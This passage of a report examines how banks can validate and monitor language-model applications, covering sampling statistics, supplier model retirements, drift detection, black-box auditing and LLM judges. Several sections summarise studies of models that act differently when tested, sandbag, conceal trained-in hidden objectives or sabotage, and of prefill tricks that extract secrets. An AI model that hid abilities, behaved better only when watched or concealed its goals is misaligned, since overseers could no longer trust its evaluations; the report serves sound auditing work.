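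Nobody can therefore correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better when watched. Developers' own figures don't yet help much. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little or nothing on whether test awareness made those choices better or worse. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose or might act more safely than it otherwise would.

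None of these experiments used a bank's application, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether models behave differently during a bank's validation. The effect may be smaller for the policy assistant, because if the validator takes a question about passport copies from the clerks' logs and sends it through the live application, the model receives the same text it would get from a clerk. The task also offers no shortcut for the model to avoid.

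An agent that opens accounts is more worrying. A validator might give it an invented customer with a fake address and a passport number made up of zeros, and the agent might check this customer more carefully than a real one. The bank can look for this by comparing error rates in tests and in real use, but it needs a lot of data. If the agent gets 1% of test cases and 2% of real cases wrong, the bank needs about 2,300 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

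### Scorecards and samples

Defenders of testing can reply that banks have always validated models on samples, which can also be unrepresentative. Even if the scorecard had predicted perfectly on branch loans, validators would have learned nothing about broker customers. Borrowers in a recession don't default independently either. A sceptic who rejects tests of language models because the sample might be unrepresentative would have to reject much ordinary validation too.

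The reply is correct but incomplete. A scorecard's validator uses samples only to learn about borrowers, because she can learn what the scorecard computes without them. If credit scores range from 300 to 850 and debt ratios are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 55,651 possible combinations, and a computer can calculate the prediction for each in less than a second. The formula also guarantees that applicants with the same debt ratio and scores of 680 and 681 get almost the same estimate.

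A language model offers neither advantage. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible questions to test. The credit experiment also shows that similar questions can get different answers, so the validator can't safely infer the model's answer to a question she hasn't tested from its answers to similar ones. She has to sample both the clerks' questions and the model's responses.

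Testing can become more representative over time if the policy expert picks the 100 logged answers for each week's check at random, because these are answers to real questions. A year without an error would give 5,200 clean tests and a bound of about 0.06% on the error rate, if the application and its use stayed the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino likewise want banks to use logs of real use in later rounds of validation. But the bank has to run the application for a year to get this evidence, which is acceptable only where a single wrong answer does little harm.

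### Looking for failures on purpose

A random sample is an inefficient way to find a particular weakness. In the loan summary example, suppose the model omits a guarantee only when the accounts mention it solely in a footnote. This is true of 2% of the accounts, and the model misses the guarantee in 20% of those, so it fails on 0.4% of all accounts. A random sample of 300 has a 30% chance of containing no failures.

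A validator who suspects that the application misses information in footnotes can test it on 100 accounts of this kind and should find about 20 omissions. This gives her a specific fault that the developers can reproduce, which she needs for effective challenge. They might change the application to search the footnotes separately, and she can test the new version on another 100 accounts.

To find weaknesses the validator doesn't already suspect, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest representing each input's meaning as a list of numbers, grouping inputs with similar numbers, and measuring performance in each group. This can reveal a group with poor performance even if the overall average is good. But the 3/n bound applies to each group separately. To bound the failure rate at 1% in each of twenty groups, the validator would need about 6,000 tests with no failures, 300 for each group.

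AI developers also search for failures this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and discusses the limits of each. A bank's testers could try scanned pages, accounts in two currencies, or guarantees that the company calls by another name, and keep changing the accounts until the summary goes wrong.

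The number of failures the testers find doesn't measure how often the application fails. Twenty failures in 100 attempts may only mean that the testers are good at finding failures. If they find none, they still can't use the 3/n bound, because they didn't choose their cases at random.

The validator who tested footnotes can still calculate an overall failure rate, because she picked her 100 accounts at random from a group whose size she can find out. She counts the bank's past loan files, finds that 2% have guarantees only in footnotes, and multiplies this by the 20% that the model missed. She then does the same for the other 98% of accounts and adds the two results. For an assistant that staff may ask anything, she can keep finding failures, but she can't calculate an overall rate because she has no past files from which to estimate how common each kind of request will be.

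## How long do test results stay valid?

A failure rate describes the application that the validator tested, and six months later the bank may be running a different version. The scorecard uses the same formula until the developers change it, so its approval becomes outdated mainly because borrowers and markets change. The policy assistant's approval also becomes outdated as clerks ask new questions. But the supplier can also alter or withdraw the assistant's model, and the bank's staff keep editing the manual, the search and the instructions.

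### Suppliers' terms

A bank can keep a logistic regression for twenty years, but when a model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier decides when to switch it off. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a similar page from OpenAI, and Microsoft's *model retirements*, which covers the models Microsoft hosts for other companies.

| Supplier | Usual notice | Recent example |
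|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Microsoft | Retirement date fixed at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with no extensions | Two versions of GPT-4o: retired on 31 March 2026 and replaced with GPT-5.1 |

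If the policy assistant's validation took twelve weeks, 60 days would not be enough to repeat it. Anthropic also publishes earliest retirement dates (9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2), so a bank can start sooner. But it may not know which model to test, because Microsoft names the official replacement only about three or four months before a model retires.

On Microsoft's standard service, customers can refuse automatic upgrades, but then the application stops working when the model is retired. For high-risk or regulated uses, Microsoft recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification. Upgrades can also remove settings. Newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting, so a bank that tested its application at a low temperature can't keep that setting when it moves to one of them.

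Many developers outside banking are late to replace retired models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code on GitHub and estimated that developers made 82% of their switches away from retired models after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the notes attached to these changes mentioned a test suite. Banks control changes more strictly than most of these projects, so their figures are probably better. Kim also found that applications that retrieve documents, like the policy assistant, typically needed 155 new lines of code for the switch, compared with 6 for applications that only send a prompt.

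### Measured changes in behaviour

In the best-known measurement, now dated, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports their finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

An update that improves a model on average can still make some answers worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive models whose weights anyone can download. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, the newer model in each pair failed at least 8% of those the older one had solved. In another test, one older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor named the howler monkey.

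These were small models, so the 8% is a poor guide to what banks buy today, but the effect still matters. If a new model corrects 3% of the policy assistant's answers and makes another 2% wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but clerks get 200 wrong answers a day to questions the assistant used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts which answers will go wrong, so the bank has to look for them.

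A model's name may also refer to different versions at different times. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT models in conversations where a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. When they retested one ChatGPT-5 model under the same name two months later, the balance between helpful and harmful replies had reversed. The name ended in "latest", a label that OpenAI can move to a new version.

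A supplier can change an assistant without changing the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores for how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of pseudo-science in October 2025. The average score on Grok's website rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, while it stayed at 24.8 through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses. New standing instructions on the website probably caused the rise. A bank that gives its staff a ready-made assistant such as Copilot runs the same risk, because the supplier writes some of the assistant's instructions.

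### Fixing the version

The simplest precaution is to request a snapshot, a version that the supplier promises not to change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that five of the nine suppliers they examined document how to request one. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept one model name for nineteen months while it changed the underlying model in ten documented releases.

A snapshot prevents most planned changes but can't guarantee the same behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude identifier whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update, but one component of the model's bias still halved, while a closely related one did not change. Faults can also change a model's behaviour. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet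 4.

Banks can watch for such changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model connections for over four months. Every hour, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, which many companies host. The method costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $332 for an hourly test of 100 algebra questions.

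But many suppliers don't reveal these probabilities, and new hardware may change them without making any difference to clerks. The bank should therefore record each alarm and treat it as a reason to test the application. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a model with a stored baseline and logs its stable periods and changes. A validator could use that log to check whether the bank tested the application after each change.

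### Rerunning a stored test set

When the bank knows that something has changed, it can run its stored questions on both the old and new versions and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old policy assistant answers 570 of 600 questions correctly (95%) and the new one answers 552 correctly (92%). The comparison might show that the new version fixed 8 of the old version's errors but got 26 questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly.

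Some answers would change through randomness alone, but about equally often in both directions. If each of the 34 changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, the chance of 26 or more being for the worse would be:

Σ C(34, k) / 2³⁴ for k = 26 to 34 ≈ 0.0015

That is about one in 700, so the decline is almost certainly real. The validator can also read the 26 spoiled answers. If most of them concern accounts that one person runs for another, she knows what the developers have to fix.

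Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate limit for each category of risk and blocking any update that breaches one. In a small trial of seven Claude models, tasks with a strict output format varied more between models than database and login tasks did. The researchers set their limits by intuition, and warn that strict limits can cause too many false alarms while loose ones can miss serious faults.

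*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It sorts outcomes into types, such as answering, declining to answer or referring the matter to a person, and computes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome for question x. D would be high if, for instance, a new model declined many more questions. But if the old version answers "six years" and the new one "five years", both count as answers, and D doesn't change. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well.

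It also recommends adding new questions after every update. Developers gradually learn what is in a stored question set, and its answers go out of date. If the bank changes the retention period for passport copies from six years to seven, an assistant that correctly answers "seven" will fail the old test.

Gradual change is easier to miss. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest storing the distribution of answers and comparing later distributions with either the previous one or the original. If 1% of answers shift in the same direction every month, comparing with the previous month gives a distance of only 0.01 each time, while comparing with the originally approved version gives 0.12 after a year.

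### Reviewing live answers

A stored test can't reveal a fall in accuracy caused by new kinds of questions, so the bank also has to review live answers. It should know the smallest fall this review can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of the drift studies it covers states the smallest change its own measurements could detect.

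Suppose the bank has doubled the policy expert's weekly sample from 100 answers to 200. Normally 95% of answers are right, counting a failure to answer as an error. Accuracy then falls to 92%, which means 300 more errors a day at 10,000 questions a day.

At 95%, a random sample of 200 contains 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The bank wants a false alarm in no more than 5% of weeks. If X is the number of errors, the binomial distribution gives:

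P(X ≥ 15) = 7.8%
P(X ≥ 16) = 4.4%

The bank therefore sets the alarm at 16 errors. If accuracy has fallen to 92%, the average number of errors is also 16, and one week's review has only a 54% chance of reaching the alarm level and revealing the fall.

| Answers reviewed | Errors that raise the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 54% |
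| 400 | 28 | 4.8% | 79% |
| 800 | 51 | 4.8% | 96% |

If each answer takes three minutes to check, 200 answers take ten hours and 800 take a full working week. The bank could instead check 200 answers each week and wait. After four weeks at 92%, there is a 95% chance that at least one weekly check has raised the alarm. But if the assistant hadn't changed, there would still be a 17% chance of a false alarm over the four weeks. Combining the four weeks' answers and using the limit for 800 reduces the chance of a false alarm to 4.8%, although the bank then has to wait the full four weeks.

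The experts' standards may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) attributes part of the apparent decline of language models to rising standards among the people who grade them. A policy expert who becomes stricter could lower the result from 95% to 92% even if the assistant hasn't changed. The bank can check for this by mixing some old answers into each week's sample and seeing whether the expert still gives them the same grades.

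### Triggers for a fresh validation

Abraham and Bucknall propose that a supplier's duties should depend on what has changed. A large shift in ability would require a new evaluation, a drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and the supplier would have to disclose any change to components such as filters. The thresholds they give are only illustrations. The invented bank could write similar rules for its own application:

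| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier retires the model | The validator repeats the full validation before the switch |
| Developers edit the instructions or search | They rerun the stored questions and add 100 new ones |
| The policy department changes a rule | It corrects the stored answers, and developers retest every question about the rule |
| The weekly sample contains 16 errors | The validator reads them and decides whether to suspend the assistant |
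| More than 5% of questions fall outside the approved purpose | The validator reviews the purpose and the test questions |

The bank also reviews the whole assistant every year, because ten small edits can each pass their own test without anyone examining their combined effect.

### Continuous verification and its owner

Some people would make this repeated checking the main form of assurance. Leebaert (2026), in *Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track*, wants each decision tested so that users can trust an AI's judgement. The case for this is good, because an approval rests on how one version behaved over a few days, and the supplier may withdraw that version about a year later. Tests before launch also can't cover the new uses that clerks find afterwards, which appear only in the logs.

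But if the assistant's owner does the checking, the challenge isn't independent. Suppose the head of branches gets tired of false alarms and raises the limit from 16 errors to 20. False alarms fall from about two a year to one every seven years, but the chance of noticing the drop to 92% in a given week also falls, from 54% to 18%. His reports to management would still be accurate and would look better than before.

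Monitoring also does not test whether the design is sound. If the developers had been allowed to count answers with missing exceptions as correct, the weekly accuracy figure would have stayed at 95% however many exceptions the assistant dropped. The owner's count of errors would not have led anyone to ask whether clerks need a language model to look up a retention period.

If the validator ran continuous verification, that would address the owner's incentives, but at ten hours a week for each application, twenty applications would occupy five people full-time. It would take less of the validator's time if the owner ran the review and the validator set the alarm threshold, regraded a few answers each week and approved any change to the definition of an error.

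She would still need to question the design. Any owner could have counted the scorecard's defaults, but only someone who doubted the formula would have counted the broker loans separately.

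## How much can validators learn without the developer's information?

The scorecard's validator thought of counting the broker loans separately because she could read the formula and knew which loans it was based on. When a bank buys access to a general-purpose model, the developer keeps the equivalent information private: the training data, the weights and most of its own test results. The validator can send the model any text, read the reply, and study whatever the developer has published.

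A validator can see far more of the application than of the model. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI failures, a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds the logs, the instructions in force, the documents that the search draws on and the records of any agent's actions. Researchers call access to inputs and outputs alone black-box access, and access to the weights and internal computations white-box access.

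### What US guidance expects of bought models

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or methodology behind its product. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design and development data, to have someone inside or outside the bank validate the product, and to keep comparing its outputs with outcomes.

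A bank can understand data it has never seen if the vendor describes them well. If a scorecard's vendor discloses that it used branch loans from twelve lenders, a validator whose bank lends through brokers can object from that description alone. A language model's developer may describe its data just as accurately as web pages, licensed books and computer-generated text, but this won't help the validator guess which country's passport rules the model learned.

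These provisions don't formally cover generative AI. A bank that applies them anyway can test and monitor the model, but it depends on the developer for information about the model's design and data.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers have studied how much the withheld information matters by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it. In the best-known experiment, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that grades answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing the fault. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four results are too few to separate the effect of access from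 the skill of the teams.

AI agents can repeat the search many times, since each one starts without knowing the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used this game to develop them. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for reading the model's internal computations, and a bank normally has neither for a model it buys. A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations with each model, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts.

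Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

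| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The first words of the model's answer, with a second AI writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's internal computations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The two middle methods don't need the weights, yet they beat every white-box tool in the comparison. The "honesty" tool made the investigator perform worse, partly because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word, and the most effective methods for uncovering it included beginning the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue.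 White-box methods also helped, but less.

A bank's validator may not be able to use the best of these methods. Cywiński and colleagues count the methods as black-box because they use only text, but acknowledge that some require more than standard access. If the supplier accepts only ordinary chat messages, 35.5% is the more relevant figure. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the ranking of the tools is probably more useful to a bank than the rates.

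### More access, with mixed results

Methods that use the weights have since improved. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. The add-on raised the investigator's success rate on the same 56 models to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so the add-on's advantage over black-box tools could be very small.

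Another method needs less than full access. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with others.

Auditors with white-box access can also be badly wrong. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. With access to the models' internals, the team classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. By contrast, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's usual audit caught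 all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both harmless ones, though nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

How well a model conceals its behaviour seems to matter at least as much as how much access validators have. The hardest models in AuditBench had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing it. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

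This is fairly good news for banks, because the faults they worry about most are rarely concealed. A model that drops exceptions from the passport rules will do so for anyone who asks the right question. In other respects, planted flaws are too easy to find. The auditor knows that there is something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. A model that misses guarantees only when they appear in footnotes has not been narrowly trained to do so, and its flaw may therefore leave fainter traces.

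### A case where queries were enough

An auditor can do very well without the weights if the model has a well-defined task. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested this on 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. Each model resembles a scorecard, since it takes 25 defined facts about a patient and returns one number. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of the models. One, for instance, predicted lower risk for older patients.

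The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest reversal of a risk factor. The auditor also wrote its own formula for each model. Liu and Yang repeated the exercise for two neural networks with the weights available, and the formula's fit hardly changed. It captured 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

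The auditor's instructions helped it a great deal. They defined every input, explained what counted as a problem and named three kinds to look for. A simple script written to find those three kinds caught all 24 flaws. The planted flaws were also large, and the models weren't trained to hide them. These factors, along with a much stronger auditor, help explain the gap between 96% here and 35.5% in AuditBench.

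In Liu and Yang's tests, the auditor also raised false alarms. It reported an average of 17 problems for each model without a planted flaw and 10 for each model with one. Most of the reports that failed the researchers' check described real but tiny irregularities, and about 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't there. A bank that used such an auditor would then need to test each report, which it could do with more queries once it had decided how large an irregularity must be to matter.

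The auditor also found 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later. It had described the models accurately, but the models had learned a lot of noise. Only the later patients' outcomes could show which relationships were real.

### Missing information and a missing specification

Access gives a validator the information that the developer withheld. The experiments give little reason to think that access also makes up for a missing specification.

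Suppose the developer gave the invented bank's validator the weights, the training text and all the internal tests. For the policy assistant, she could search the training text for mentions of passport copies. If "five years" appeared far more often than "six years", she would suspect that the assistant sometimes gives the wrong period, and could write fifty questions to find out. The developer's information would save her time, and she would check each answer against the manual.

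If the validator were assessing Copilot for all staff, she would have the same files but wouldn't know what to search for, because she couldn't learn from the weights what the next employee will use it for.

In planted-flaw experiments, nobody has to judge whether a finding matters, because the organisers write down the fault beforehand and grade every guess against it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models also had problems inherited from the original Llama. An investigator who reported one of these would have found a real fault but been marked wrong. A bank has no such record of the fault, so somebody would have to decide whether the finding mattered.

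Even with an answer key, evidence from inside a model can be hard to interpret. One AuditBench model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A white-box tool picked up signs of text about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits in a replica of the March 2025 model, but the model never stated the objective they served. Better tools may well solve this problem.

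### Substitutes for access

Banks can use several partial substitutes for the developer's information. They differ in which of the four parts of a specification they supply:

| Substitute | Purpose | Method and assumptions | Development data | Outcome that shows error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Broad uses | Little | Little | Only in the developer's tests |
| Disclosures counted in the transparency index | Permitted and prohibited uses | Depends on the company | Usually little | None for the bank's use |
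| EU documents for customers | Intended tasks, in general terms | General description | Public summary | None for the bank's use |
| Third-party evaluation | None | Rarely any | Rarely any | Only in the evaluator's tests |
| Open weights | None | Every parameter, but no list of assumptions | Usually none | None |

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and known weaknesses. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 included behaviours that the company's auditing agent had found. A validator can check whether each reported weakness appears in her own application. She should be more careful with the test scores, because the developer chose the tests and wants to sell the model.

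*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that they often publish evaluations with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If 30 of 100 test questions were in the training data, and the model answered all of those correctly but only 70% of the rest, it would score 79%, and a bank would overestimate its accuracy on new questions by nine points. The policy assistant's validator avoided this problem by using new, unpublished questions.

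The index awards one point for each of 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed the list and made some items stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, adds that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

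A bank could compare suppliers on the items that bear on validation, such as the subjects the training data covers, its overlap with tests, and the change log. It shouldn't choose by total score, which also counts water use and organisation charts. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing data and other resources. Business customers who ask may therefore get answers, though these companies could have less to hide.

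### Documentation duties in the European Union

The most detailed documents that EU law requires go to regulators. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document its training, testing and evaluation results, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build the model into their own systems receive a separate set of information, and the developer may protect its trade secrets.

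A bank that builds a policy assistant would probably qualify for the second set, but one that buys Copilot as a finished product might not, because it isn't building anything. Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what the developer has to provide, starting with the tasks the model is meant to perform, the systems it can be integrated into and the acceptable use policies. An entry such as "answering questions, summarising and writing code" might well satisfy the law and still be too general a statement of purpose for a validator to judge whether a missing exception is an error.

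Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The summary could reveal broad sources, but it is unlikely to let a validator search for passport rules.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, contains a standard documentation form. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the form marks which items are for customers and which are for the authorities. A bank could use the blank form to see what information its supplier already has, and ask for more of it in the contract. The AI Office's enforcement powers start in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from the British technology-law society SCL. A bank with an older model may therefore have to wait until 2027.

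### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could see information that the developer won't show a bank, but evaluators often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. Some developers don't disclose who did the evaluation, so a bank can't check the evaluator's competence and independence as it would its own validator's.

Another problem is that an evaluation may not test what a bank needs to know. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, concerns abilities that could make a model dangerous to the public. A model could pass every test for those abilities and still leave guarantees out of loan summaries.

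Several banks could hire one evaluator to examine a model under a confidentiality agreement. SR 26-2 already allows outside parties to validate vendor products. The evaluator might check whether the training data contained the banks' test questions, then report the answer without revealing the data. But the banks would have to tell the evaluator which errors to look for, so each bank would first need to specify how it would use the model.

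### Models a bank can inspect itself

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a bank can run the model on its own computers. The bank can then avoid the problem of supplier updates by keeping one version for as long as it likes, and it can try white-box tools without asking permission.

It can also read the model's probabilities directly, which makes some rare errors much easier to measure. Suppose the model begins its answer to the passport question with "five" instead of "six" once in a thousand times. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, a validator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. With the probabilities, she can see the 0.1% in a single run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends giving outside evaluators this kind of access for the same reason. This works best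 for answers of a word or two. A model can word a summary that leaves out a guarantee in many ways, so the validator would still have to generate summaries and read them.

Open weights rarely come with the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for the data. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. The EU's rules may not help. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out that the duty to inform customers generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence. A bank that switches to an open-weight model in order to inspect it could end up with less documentation.

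The bank may also give up some performance by using an open model. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The gap was wider on some tasks. In a test that involved finding several facts in a very long text, a closed Google model scored 89% and an open DeepSeek model scored 41%. That could matter a great deal for loan files, where a guarantee may appear once in hundreds of pages.

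A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that full disclosure is possible by releasing a model's weights, data and training code. With these, a validator could trace a suspicious answer about passports to the training documents behind it, but she would still need her bank's manual to know that the answer was wrong.

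## Can a second AI model or a human reviewer do the challenger's work?

The policy expert takes about three minutes to check one of the assistant's answers against the manual. At 10,000 questions a day, checking every answer would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than sixty people. Banks therefore look for cheaper alternatives, such as having a second language model grade the first one's answers or relying on the employee who is about to use an answer to notice if it is wrong.

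### How an LLM judge is calibrated

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It receives the question, the model's answer, grading instructions and sometimes an expert's correct answer. For the policy assistant, the instructions might be to fail any answer that contradicts the manual or leaves out an applicable exception. The judge returns a grade, usually with a reason.

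To find out how far it can trust the grades, the bank has experts grade some of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they grade 1,000 answers and find 50 wrong:

| Experts' grade | Judge fails it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Right (950) | 19 | 931 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 971 answers, or 97.1%, but a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 95% of the time. The bank learns more from the judge's detection rate, which is 40 of the 50 wrong answers (80%), and its false-alarm rate, which is 19 of the 950 correct answers (2%). Because there are only 50 wrong answers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

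The bank can use these two rates to correct the judge's figures. If p is the share of live answers that are wrong, the judge will fail a share f:

f = 0.80p + 0.02(1 − p)

and so:

p = (f − 0.02) / 0.78

If the judge fails 7% of answers one week, about 6.4% of all answers that week are actually wrong. The correction works only while both rates stay the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers, so the bank would have to recalibrate whenever it changed either one.

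Calibration is harder where experts disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations, several of them in finance, compare pieces of work such as memos and spreadsheets. An automated grader agreed with the experts' choices 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Near-expert agreement is therefore a low standard for a control. Choosing the better of two memos is also a different skill from noticing that one omits a guarantee.

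### Judges and models that resemble them

When a clerk has just typed a question, there is no prewritten correct answer to compare with the model's answer. A second AI model that grades the answer without other help has to rely on what it learned in training, which may include the same mistakes the first model learned.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers separately measured each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled the judge's. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family ranked a small Qwen model above a larger Meta model, rating them 71% and 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice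 version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

Kim and colleagues describe how shared mistakes distort a score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge would answer 900 correctly. Of the 200 questions that the model gets wrong, the judge also gets 70 wrong. On 42 of those it has the same wrong answer in mind, so it passes the model's. The judge's other 30 mistakes fall on questions that the model got right, and it fails those answers. The model's score is:

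800 − 30 + 42 = 812

The judge's overall score is 81.2%, very close to the true score of 80%, even though the judge passed 42 of the 200 wrong answers. A bank that compared only the overall scores would think the judge was nearly perfect.

In their data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A bank that upgrades its application but keeps an old judge may therefore underestimate the improvement.

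The judge depends less on its own knowledge if it has something to compare the answer with. For the policy assistant's 600 test questions, it can use the experts' answers. For live questions, the bank can give it the passages that the search program found. But if the search missed the page with the exception for customers under eighteen, the judge gets the same incomplete passages, and nothing in them shows that the answer is wrong. A judge from another supplier would have the same problem, but letting the judge run its own search of the manual might help.

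### Two checkers that miss the same errors

A bank might hope that two checkers will catch nearly everything. Suppose each of them misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

But if the second checker misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the share is:

0.20 × 0.60 = 12%

The policy assistant gives about 170 wrong answers a day, going by its approval test. The overlap between the checkers makes a large difference to how many of these reach the clerks:

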